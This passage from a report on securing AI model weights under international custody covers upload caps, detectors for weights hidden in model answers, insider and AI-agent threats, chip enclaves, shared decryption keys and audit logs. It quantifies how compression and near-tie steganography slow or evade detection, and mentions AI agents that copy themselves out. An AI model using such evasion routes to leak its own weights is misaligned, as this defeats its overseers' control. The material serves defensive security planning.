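An operator could therefore set the cap at 170 kilobits per second, leaving aside the small overhead for addressing messages. A thief who took over the entire channel would need:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 170,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 18 months

During those 18 months, no user would receive a genuine answer. A thief who wanted to go unnoticed could use only a small part of the channel, because users would complain about strange answers.

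*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) made an early and detailed case for capping how much data can leave a facility. A cap keeps working even if attackers control every computer inside, provided that the device enforcing it on the outgoing cable has not been compromised. That device can be very simple, and an operator can install several from different makers. If two devices on the same cable give different readings, at least one is faulty or has been tampered with, and inspectors have a reason to visit.

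Greenblatt also points out that answers need far fewer than 17 bits per token. A weaker, harmless model outside the facility can predict most of what the stronger model will write, so the facility has to send only the corrections. A small experiment reported in the post got below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit, the example service would need 10 kilobits per second, and a thief would need about 25 years to remove the weights. The operator can reduce the outgoing data further by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside and sending only final answers.

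How well caps would work at a real company is uncertain. Greenblatt gave them about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to resort to physical entry, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed. Some called rate limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different facilities, because the result depends heavily on model size and traffic. The SL5 draft requires a cap but doesn't specify the figure.

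### When the cap stops working

A cap gives little protection to small files. At 170 kilobits per second, a model with one billion weights can leave in about 13 hours, and the 4-gigabyte add-on in the example ledger can leave in a little over two days. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, are smaller still, and no cap will keep in a training trick that an engineer can explain in conversation. RAND notes in a later report that these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

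Heavy traffic is another problem. Greenblatt cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 1.5 million tokens a second, or 26 megabits per second at 17 bits per token. A thief in full control of such a channel could remove the example model in three and a half days. Dividing the service among several buildings would not help if the thief could take a different part of the model from each. A cap is therefore much better suited to a ministry, a laboratory or a modest number of companies than to a mass-market chatbot.

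Compression also shortens the time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress weights much further than a company would for everyday use, because the thief can accept having to repair the damage later with extra training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about fourteenfold, and lost little accuracy. The example model starts at 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to the same level would shrink it about sevenfold. The researchers also suggest that ratios of 100 or more may be possible for larger models, but their evidence is mainly how closely the compressed weights resemble the originals, with much less from tests of a restored model.

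| Outbound limit | One terabyte | After sevenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 170 kilobits per second | 18 months | 11 weeks |

The shorter time greatly reduces the thief's risk of being caught. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so the thief's chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 18 months succeeds about 0.4 per cent of the time, and one who needs 11 weeks about 46 per cent. An inspectorate should therefore base the cap on the smallest useful version of a model, and lower it as compression improves.

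They also tested defences and found hidden marks in the weights the most attractive, because they are cheap and fairly robust. Such marks do not prevent theft, but if each stored copy had its own, inspectors who found a stolen model could trace it to a specific drive in the ledger.

### Looking for weights hidden in answers

A thief might hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers while keeping those answers normal-looking. Security researchers call this steganography. Defenders have a good way to look for it because they can work out what the model should have written.

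A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a trusted computer runs the same model on the same question with the same seed, it should pick the same tokens, so data hidden in the original output would show up as differences. But runs without hidden data also differ slightly, because chips round off numbers and may add them in a different order each time, which can change the result when two tokens are almost tied.

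*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed around this idea. A server at the boundary records each question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server re-runs a random selection and estimates how likely a machine running the model correctly would have been to produce each token. It flags very unlikely tokens for a security team to investigate. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the second server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token.

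They tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that an undetected thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. If a facility sends out a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. At the example facility, the theft would take roughly 300 years instead of 18 months, or about 43 years with sevenfold compression.

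The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and its introduction as 0.01 per cent. Even the lower rate would produce one false alarm a second at the example facility if applied to single tokens, so an operator needs a way to combine weak signals over time.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a way to detect exfiltration by checking a model's answers for mismatched tokens. Counting the answers with a mismatch does not work, because 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The test also considers how close the competing tokens were, since rounding errors rarely explain a mismatch between tokens that were far apart.

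The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it updates the score as follows:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, q is the highest plausible rate of such mismatches in honest traffic, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. If somebody is leaking data, suspicious answers become more frequent and the score grows quickly.

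The complete test averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. A theorem from 1939 limits the chance that honest traffic will ever reach that level to 1 in 200. An unlucky calibration sample adds up to another 1 in 200, so the total risk of a false accusation is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring continues. Inspectors could check the score after every answer without increasing that risk. The guarantee holds only while the kinds of question, the model and the serving software stay as they were during calibration, so any substantial change requires recalibration.

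The authors tried the test on four open models with up to 32 billion weights. A thief who did not know the seed fared badly. In 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each model, the test caught every leak, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never accused an honest stream. A thief who knows the seed can confine the changes to near-ties, where they resemble rounding errors. Detection within 250 answers then depended heavily on the model and on how much data the thief hid in each token:

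| Model | Slowest leak | Middle leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 46% at 0.018 bits | 100% at 0.036 bits |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 bits | 0% at 0.024 bits | 2% at 0.046 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 bits | 100% at 0.026 bits | 100% at 0.047 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 0% at 0.017 bits | 0% at 0.030 bits |

The test worked least well on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which use only part of their weights for each token, as many large models do. That is worrying, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible.

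They also tried an alarm based on the earlier method by Rinberg and colleagues, which went off at the first token the method classed as dangerous. Against the thief without the seed, it missed every leak and went off on every honest stream. The earlier paper did not specify how to combine warnings over time, so this tested only one possible version. Even so, the 200-fold figure is not a sound basis for planning a facility until someone has shown that the alarms are usable in practice.

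For the example facility, the leaks that the new test missed are too slow to matter for the full weights. At 0.030 bits per token, 10,000 tokens a second carry about 300 hidden bits per second, and the model would take more than 800 years to leave. At Altman's figure for OpenAI's traffic, it would take about five and a half years, or nine months after sevenfold compression. Small secrets are at risk in any facility. A 256-bit encryption key could leave in nine answers of 1,000 tokens, so keys should be kept in separate hardware that the machine generating answers cannot read.

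### Staff, managers and AI agents

These measures on the cable don't stop someone from walking out with a drive. The experts in RAND's study generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, whether they act from a grievance, for money or under threat. Some insisted on limiting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible.

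A rough calculation supports giving fewer people access. Suppose that one employee in a hundred would give in to a bribe or a threat. The chance of having at least one such person is 26 per cent among 30 people with access and 95 per cent among 300. Requiring two people for every sensitive act greatly reduces the risk, because the chance that both members of a random pair are corruptible is about 1 in 10,000.

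The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present in the protected area at all times. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them a weight custodian. A custodian must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and engineers just one rank below.

Custodians belong to the highest of five staff tiers. All employees fill in a long personal disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. Employees must report foreign contacts from the third tier up and give notice of travel from the fourth. In the top two tiers, the company also interviews employees and people who know them. Custodians accept restrictions on later jobs and intensive monitoring of their work, and the company screens them again every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at the lowest tier.

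A private company cannot consult intelligence files, and privacy laws limit how closely it can watch its staff. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may be too weak for the attacker they describe, and that companies may need help from government. They also leave open how to apply equivalent checks to employees who are not American, a difficulty an international facility would face every time it hired someone.

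Managers are harder to guard against than engineers, because the calculation about pairs holds only if nobody chooses who works with whom. A manager who draws up the rota can put two accomplices on the same shift. Other managers may control the list of approved software, the level of the cap or the vetting files. Rotating pairs at random makes collusion harder, as does splitting these powers between departments that report to different people. Both measures are much weaker if the company's leadership is involved.

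AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, are a newer kind of insider. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct insider threat, but leaves specific countermeasures to later versions. Many existing controls still help. The cap applies whether a person or a model tries to take the weights out, and code that a model writes must be tested and signed before it can run in a Weight Enclave.

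Staff vetting has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, which have no past employers to contact. Two copies of the same model are also a poor substitute for two independent people, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. At least one of the two approvals for any operation on the weights should therefore come from a human. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that checking answers by re-running them on a trusted copy cannot catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the copy would produce the same answer.

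### When the operator is the suspect

The discussion so far applies to an organisation that wants to keep its weights inside the facility, but under custody the organisation may want to take a copy out. RAND assumed a foreign thief in most of its analysis, and warned that security will be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

The SL5 draft makes the company's own security chief or site manager responsible for certifying the building, but asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It would provide almost none to an inspectorate. A separate RAND report on compliance outlines four ways to enforce AI security: government regulation, government approval of developers for federal work, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government support. All four leave the checking to one government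 or to the industry itself.

Most of the physical design could stay, but control over it would have to change hands or become joint. One possible division looks like this:

| Measure | Who controls it in the SL5 draft | Possible arrangement under custody |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the building | Company's security chief or site manager | Inspectors, starting during construction |
| Outbound cap | Company | A limit fixed by agreement, with an inspectors' meter on every cable |
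| Encrypted drives | Company | Numbered and sealed drives, all listed in the ledger |
| Two-person rule | Two approved employees | One employee and one inspector |
| Staff vetting | Company | Each side vets its own people |

The mixed pair is the most valuable of these changes, because even a chief executive could not arrange a theft without an inspector's help. It is also the hardest for the host state to accept, because it puts a foreigner who may work for an intelligence service next to one of the state's most valuable secrets. A sensible compromise would let inspectors block an operation without being able to see or copy anything. For example, they could hold the key to a second lock on the storage room while the operator's staff handled the drives.

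Re-running answers would also need new arrangements. Rinberg and colleagues assume an honest checking server, records that nobody can alter and a secret random choice of which answers to check. An operator under suspicion cannot be trusted to supply these. The inspectors would have to make the random choice, and both sides would need to trust the server. The server also holds another full copy of the weights, so it needs its own entry in the ledger. Because the operator knows the seeds, the relevant results are the weaker ones, which apply to a thief who can imitate rounding errors.

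But an operator has little reason to smuggle a model out through its answers at a few hundred bits per second, because it employs the guards and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Checking answers is worthwhile mainly against outside hackers, junior staff and AI agents. Against the operator, inspectors would learn more by watching the doors. They would need the right to search everyone who leaves, including company directors and visiting generals, and most governments would not readily grant that to foreigners. Greenblatt notes that even heavy searches with metal detectors could miss storage made without metal. A host state that wanted to cheat would have further options, starting with how it constructs the building.

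## Locking weights to approved chips and dividing the keys

Searches at the door matter less if a thief cannot read the drive. An operator can store the terabyte of weights only in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to approved chips running approved software. Custody would then depend on a 32-byte key, which is small enough to get past any cap on outbound data and so has to stay inside hardware that the machine's owner cannot read.

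### From encrypted file to running model

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps code and data from the owner of the machine. Products differ in the details, but loading the example model into an enclave would go roughly like this:

1. During production, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. The manufacturer also certifies a matching public key, so that anyone can check the chip's signatures.
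2. When the chip starts, it accepts only control software that the manufacturer has signed. It computes a hash of each program as it loads and stores the results, a process called measured start-up.
3. A key server elsewhere sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, its own identity and the stored hashes. This is attestation, and the random number prevents the owner from sending in an old report.
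4. The server compares the report with its lists of approved chips and programs. If everything matches, it sends the model's decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.
5. The chip blocks the host processor (the ordinary processor that feeds it work) from part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model.
6. The chip encrypts the answers and sends them out.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the AI chip to cut off the host processor before decrypting anything, and to finish encrypting before restoring the host's access.

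The custody rule belongs in step 4, because whoever controls the key server decides what the weights can be used for. For the example model, the server's rules might look like this:

| Request | Conditions | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Registered chip, approved program that logs each use | Sends the key |
| Fine-tune the model | As above, plus a new ledger entry and a program that encrypts the new weights | Sends the key |
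| Run an unlisted program | None would be enough | Refuses |

Suppose an engineer adds one line to the approved program so that it also writes the decrypted weights to a drive. The change alters the program's hash, so the server doesn't release the decryption key. The modified program still runs, but the weights stay encrypted. This rule prevents a theft that a log would only have recorded.

A matching hash shows which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is safe. An approved program may contain a mistake, or a hostile host processor may misuse its individual operations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest merging many small operations into larger ones that reviewers check as a whole, instead of checking sequences of operations. Either way, each software update needs a new review, which would be inconvenient for an operator that updates weekly.

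Encrypted copies still belong in the ledger. If the key leaks in five years, any state that has kept an encrypted copy can decrypt it and run the model. Changing the key protects only the copies that the operator encrypts afterwards.

### What current chips provide

The commercial technology is improving quickly. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms one protected area across 72 AI chips, 36 host processors and the links between them. NVIDIA says protected work runs at up to 98 per cent of normal speed, and lists the rack as in full production. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin NVL72 the first platform to offer such protection across a whole rack.

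This removes a serious obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, still listed the lack of support for work spread over several chips as the central limitation of these enclaves. One Rubin rack has ample room for the example model.

Companies have good commercial reasons to buy this protection. Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's previous generation of chips, Blackwell, to protect a model's weights on equipment at customers' sites. A customer can use the model but can't copy it, and custody requires nearly the same of a host state.

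The SL5 draft identifies two gaps. On Blackwell, both the memory isolation and the check on which code is running depend on the host processor's own enclave, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Rubin brings the host processors inside the protected area, but its AI chips still depend on them. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that independence is possible, since its AI chip controls its own memory and does not have to trust the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether chips that meet their requirements will be available in time. New security features take years to develop, so they urge AI companies to approach chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

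The other gap is that commercial designs don't aim to protect against physical attack. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes the same weakness in enclaves generally, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract secret keys from current enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations.

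The theft of an attestation key is especially damaging because the thief can write a program that imitates the chip and signs a report listing all the approved hashes. The report passes the key server's checks, so the server sends the decryption key, and the log records an ordinary start-up.

### When the owner has a screwdriver

For ordinary business, it is reasonable to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. A cloud company that opened up its servers to steal customers' models would soon lose its customers and probably face criminal charges, so the enclave mainly has to stop hackers and curious employees.

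A host state has much more to gain and much less to fear. It can send a server to a government laboratory and hire the best specialists it can find. It can also practise on identical chips bought elsewhere, a problem that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises for monitoring equipment in general. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state would have to compromise many chips to break a rule on AI development, but perhaps only one to extract a model. One compromised chip can expose the decryption key, which unlocks the whole file.

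Inspectors should therefore use today's enclaves to supplement physical security, not replace it. An enclave protects well against a network hacker or an engineer who has only software access, but poorly against an owner who has unsupervised physical access to the machine. *A system overview* likewise predicts that physical monitoring will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and that anyone is unlikely to soon make hardware that can withstand a highly capable state unguarded.

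Even honest owners need to open their machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use a figure of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on a large training run by Meta. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips fails about once a month:

50,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 694 hours, or 29 days

Each repair gives the owner an excuse to handle the hardware. An inspector would need to be present, check the replacement against the register and watch the staff destroy the old chip, which may still contain its attestation key.

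### Adding a guard to the chip

A more ambitious approach would build physical protection into the hardware, using the tamper-proof enclosures and secure processors mentioned earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains how these parts would work together. The secure processor, which the paper calls a "guarantee processor", would sit between the AI chip and the outside world so that it could inspect and encrypt all data passing between them. The enclosure would also contain all the chip's memory, and could hold several AI chips.

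If somebody drills into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys from both processors. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit is self-contained so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which should reassure a state worried that a rival might use it to destroy its data centres.

For custody, wiping the keys is a more attractive response than blowing the chips' fuses. If a false alarm wipes the keys, the operator still has the encrypted file and can ask for the key again, whereas an earthquake that set off the fuses might destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

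Petrie and colleagues describe many uses for the device. It could prove roughly where a chip is, or show that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing exactly how much computation it used. It could refuse large jobs unless the user had a current licence. States could update the rules together, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed an update would stop working. Most relevantly for custody, a leading state could lock its model to a rival's devices, so that the rival could run it in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

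The device could not detect how people use the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for software flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### How soon it could be ready

Nobody has a finished version, but Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible. They expect early versions to compromise on security and think a very high standard of physical protection could take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of their study, sets out what the guarantee processor needs, including a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and its own resistance to physical attack. It suggests that FIPS 140-3, an existing American certification for security hardware, could be a model for testing the processor.

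Ansari rates the idea "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. For related controls built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Custody would need the chips in only a few buildings, so the deployment time matters much less here than it would for a rule covering every AI chip in the world.

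Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about verification in general. They think states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, using narrow-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data centre that runs private checks. Their estimate does not apply to locked weights, because checking whether a state has kept a rule is easier than building a lock that the state cannot break.

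Retrofitting would be quicker than waiting for new chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest combining existing enclaves with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals, sensors and cameras would provide physical protection, and a server could wipe its memory when a sensor detected an intruder. This design seems well suited to custody, because inspectors would be guarding the building anyway. The sensors are its weak point, because a state that could fool them would have unlimited time to tamper with an ordinary commercial chip.

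Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That is sensible for a limit on training, where a violation takes months and inspectors can intervene partway through. It works less well for weights, because somebody may already have copied the model by the time inspectors find a broken seal, and they cannot get it back. The prospect of discovery might still deter a state, but if it did not, the wiping circuit would have to prevent the copying.

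### Dividing the key among states

If the operator runs the key server, it can approve any program, so the lock no longer restricts it. If the inspectorate runs the server alone, one corrupt official could release a model, and states might fear losing access to their own weights in a political dispute. The operator and the inspectorate could share control by dividing the key.

The usual method is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which works with curves. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five states should be able to recover it. A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to make a curve:

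f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Each state receives the height of the curve at one point:

| State | Point on the curve | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | x = 1 | 12 |
| B | x = 2 | 21 |
| C | x = 3 | 34 |
| D | x = 4 | 51 |
| E | x = 5 | 72 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points. Three states can therefore work out the curve and find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. For A, B and C, the calculation is:

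3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two states cannot do this, because their two points fit many curves, which have different heights at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

With this arrangement, a thief who steals two shares learns nothing, and the states can lose two shares without losing the model. If they lose three, nobody can open the file again. The computer that creates the shares holds the whole secret, so it should be an enclave that all five states have checked.

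Under Forethought's plan, any six of nine founding states could decrypt the weights. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's method for this. In practice, the founders would probably divide the 32-byte key and keep the terabyte of encrypted weights in ordinary storage.

The project's rules require two-thirds of the votes to release a model's weights, so the United States could block a release with its 52 per cent. But any six of the nine founders can decrypt the weights, regardless of their share of the votes. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States and could decrypt the weights over its objections. The United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would need only one more founder to reach six.

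The founders could match control of the key to their votes by encrypting the weights twice. The United States would hold one key, and any five of the other eight founders could together recover the other. The United States might not accept even this arrangement. Forethought thinks it could plausibly reject the plan's shared kill switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

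### Where the weights become whole again

Before a model can run, the states have to combine their shares of the key, and the safest place to do this is inside the enclave. Each state would run its own key server, check the chip's attestation independently and send its share encrypted so that only the chip could open it. This would improve on a single server because a corrupt official in one country could no longer release the weights alone.

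Once three shares have arrived, however, the enclave has the complete key, and the chips soon have the complete model. A model in constant use stays readable, in a building that one state controls. If that state can break into the enclave, it can copy the model without persuading anyone to release a key share. Threshold keys are therefore most useful for backups, retired models and models that the parties have agreed not to use for the time being.

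States could require the chips to request the key again at set intervals, such as every month, and to erase the old one if too few states approved the request. That would let states stop a model they had come to regret, but it would not affect a copy the host had already extracted.

Cryptographic methods can compute with data that stays encrypted or divided among several computers. Bellemare notes that people turn to enclaves partly because those methods are too slow, and few computations are more demanding than running a trillion-weight model.

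The organisational side is also undeveloped. Ansari considers a related idea, in which several governments must sign before a large training run can start, and rates it "speculative" because no prototype exists. The unanswered questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not reply. Custody would raise the same questions whenever a server restarted, which could happen at any hour.

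### Trusting a rival's chip

All of this assumes that the chip works as described. Suppose American weights are in custody in Texas, on NVIDIA chips, and Chinese inspectors have to rely on attestation. NVIDIA, an American company, certifies which chips are genuine. If the US government secretly ordered it to certify a fake chip, the key server would send the decryption key to the fake, and nobody would have to tamper physically with a genuine one. Inspectors could reduce this risk by recording each chip's public key at installation and accepting no others. They would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept copies of the chips' secret keys.

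The host state has worries of its own. A guarantee processor designed in Beijing might leak American weights or shut down American chips in a crisis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses several ways to satisfy both sides:

- The two sides could publish the design, or develop it together and justify every choice to each other. This would make a hidden weakness harder to insert. The paper mentions long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards.
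- Each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The paper gives an illustrative increase in security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the AI chip.
- Each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. The paper advises against doing the same with guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw might let one side switch off the other's chips.

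Two guarantee processors would be the most useful of these for custody, because neither side would have to trust the other's processor. But the AI chip, which holds the readable weights, is far too complicated and expensive to duplicate this way.

Even a perfect design helps only if the factory follows it. The same paper proposes inspectors at the factories, random allocation of finished devices to customers, and close examination of about one device in a thousand. Suppose a state slips doctored devices into a production run of 100,000, hoping that at least one will end up in its own 72-chip rack:

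| Doctored devices | Chance that testers examine at least one | Chance that the rack contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 52% |

So a state that wanted a good chance of success would have to accept a high risk that a doctored device reached the testers. This holds only if the allocation is truly random and the testers can recognise a doctored device. *A system overview* cites research in which a chip was sabotaged by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips, and verification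 by neutral third parties.

*A system overview* reports that researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust when inspecting nuclear warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. The paper recommends giving the search for jointly trusted processors much lower priority and having each side check results on hardware it trusts. Cankaya and colleagues have applied this principle in designing equipment that records traffic in and out of a data centre without any processor that both sides must trust. Such equipment can give inspectors evidence of how a state uses its chips, but it cannot keep the weights encrypted on a chip that the state has learned to open.

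## Logging and auditing fine-tuning runs, copies and deployments

Locks and key servers control who can open the weights, but inspectors also need to know what the operator does with them afterwards. The opening ledger lists files, so a separate log would record each time the operator fine-tunes, copies or deploys a model.

### What an entry contains

Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare their weights, training and usage data and training code, along with supporting details such as intermediate results and how heavily they used the hardware. A custody log needs something shorter that staff can fill in for every event. For the example model, three entries might look like this, with invented dates and hashes:

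| Field | Fine-tuning run | Copy | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | L-2041 | L-2042 | L-2043 |
| Parent model | A-01, hash 7be2 | A-08, hash 5d91 | A-08, hash 5d91 |
| Resulting model | A-08, hash 5d91 | A-09, hash 5d91, drive 0940 | None stored |
| Code | Training program, hash 88c4 | Copying program, hash 03af | Serving program, hash b617 |
| Data commitment | Hash of 1 billion training tokens | None | Hash of the day's questions, answers and seeds |
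| Chips and hours | 256 H100s, 16.3 hours | No AI chips | 104 H100s, 24 hours |
| Time | 3 March 18:00 to 4 March 10:17 | 4 March 11:00 to 11:17 | 5 March, all day |
| Approvers | One custodian, one inspector | One custodian, one inspector | One custodian, one inspector |

The deployment entry covers a whole day because the example facility produces about 860,000 answers a day. The answers stay in the operator's files, and the entry records a hash of them so that inspectors can detect later changes.

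Inspectors can check some fields against each other by simple arithmetic. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run should last:

6 × 10²¹ ÷ (256 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 58,600 seconds, or 16.3 hours

If the same chips were busy for 30 hours, the extra time would be enough to fine-tune another model on more than 800 million tokens. It could also have an innocent explanation, such as a hardware failure that forced the operator to repeat some of the work. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a run of this size has about an 8 per cent chance of an interruption. Entries should therefore record crashes and restarts, as well as refused requests.

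### Protecting old entries

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Ordinary database software can enforce this, but the operator's administrators control that software. A hash chain gives inspectors better protection because each entry includes the hash of the one before it.

Suppose the operator later changes L-2041 to show 26 chips instead of 256. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in L-2042. Correcting L-2042 changes its hash too, so the operator would have to correct every later entry as well. If inspectors already hold the newest hash, which is only 32 bytes long, the forged chain won't match it. The operator can still rewrite anything it has added since it last sent them a hash, so it should send one every hour or so.

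Operators can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left. This arrangement, called a Merkle tree, lets an operator prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by showing that entry and only 20 hashes.

The operator also gives inspectors a hash of the training data before a run starts, which commits the operator to those data without revealing them. The hash keeps the data secret only if nobody can guess them. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a rival could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and then instantly recognise the hash of any one-token message. They estimate that a single specialised chip could work out any meaningful message of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Operators can prevent this by hashing many records together or by adding a long random number to each record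 before hashing it.

An operator can put a false entry into a hash chain as easily as a true one, or leave an event out. Inspectors need different methods to catch each kind of cheating.

### One run from request to audit

Suppose an engineer wants to adapt the example model to insurance work, using a billion tokens of letters and claims. The request lists the parent model, the training program, the expected number of chips and hours, and a hash of the letters. A custodian and an inspector approve it. The operator then opens a log entry before training starts, so that the run stays on record even if it goes badly.

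The key server finds the training program on its approved list and releases the key to the 256 chips. Overnight, the chips run 250 training steps, in each of which they read 4 million tokens and then slightly adjust all the weights. At agreed points, the program saves its intermediate results and sends their hashes to the log. The new weights are ready by mid-morning. The program encrypts them, and the operator enters them in the ledger as A-08 and closes the log entry.

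A week later, inspectors use random numbers to choose parts of the run to check. The operator retrieves the saved results for those parts, and a trusted machine repeats the calculations. If the results match, inspectors have good evidence that those parts of the run happened as described.

Inspectors who have confirmed that a declaration is accurate still don't know whether the run was allowed. Baker and colleagues treat compliance with the rules as a separate check, because an operator might honestly declare prohibited data and hope that nobody notices. In the insurance example, the trusted machine would also have to search the billion tokens for anything other than insurance letters.

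### Replaying blocks of a run

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the run itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a method that makes it possible to repeat only small pieces. AFTune is meant for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see, and who worry that the company may skip some of the work or tamper with the result.

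A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one below. AFTune divides a run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. If the example model has 100 layers, and each block covers 4 layers and 16 steps, the run has 25 × 16 = 400 blocks.

The company saves only what crosses the edges of a block, including the data that pass between layers, the corrections that training sends back through them, the weights at the start and end of the block, and the optimiser state. The optimiser state is a set of running averages the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. The company gives the customer hashes of all this as the run proceeds.

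To check a block, a hardware enclave loads the saved data, confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the calculation, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the company cannot alter a block without causing either an error within it or a mismatch with an adjacent block.

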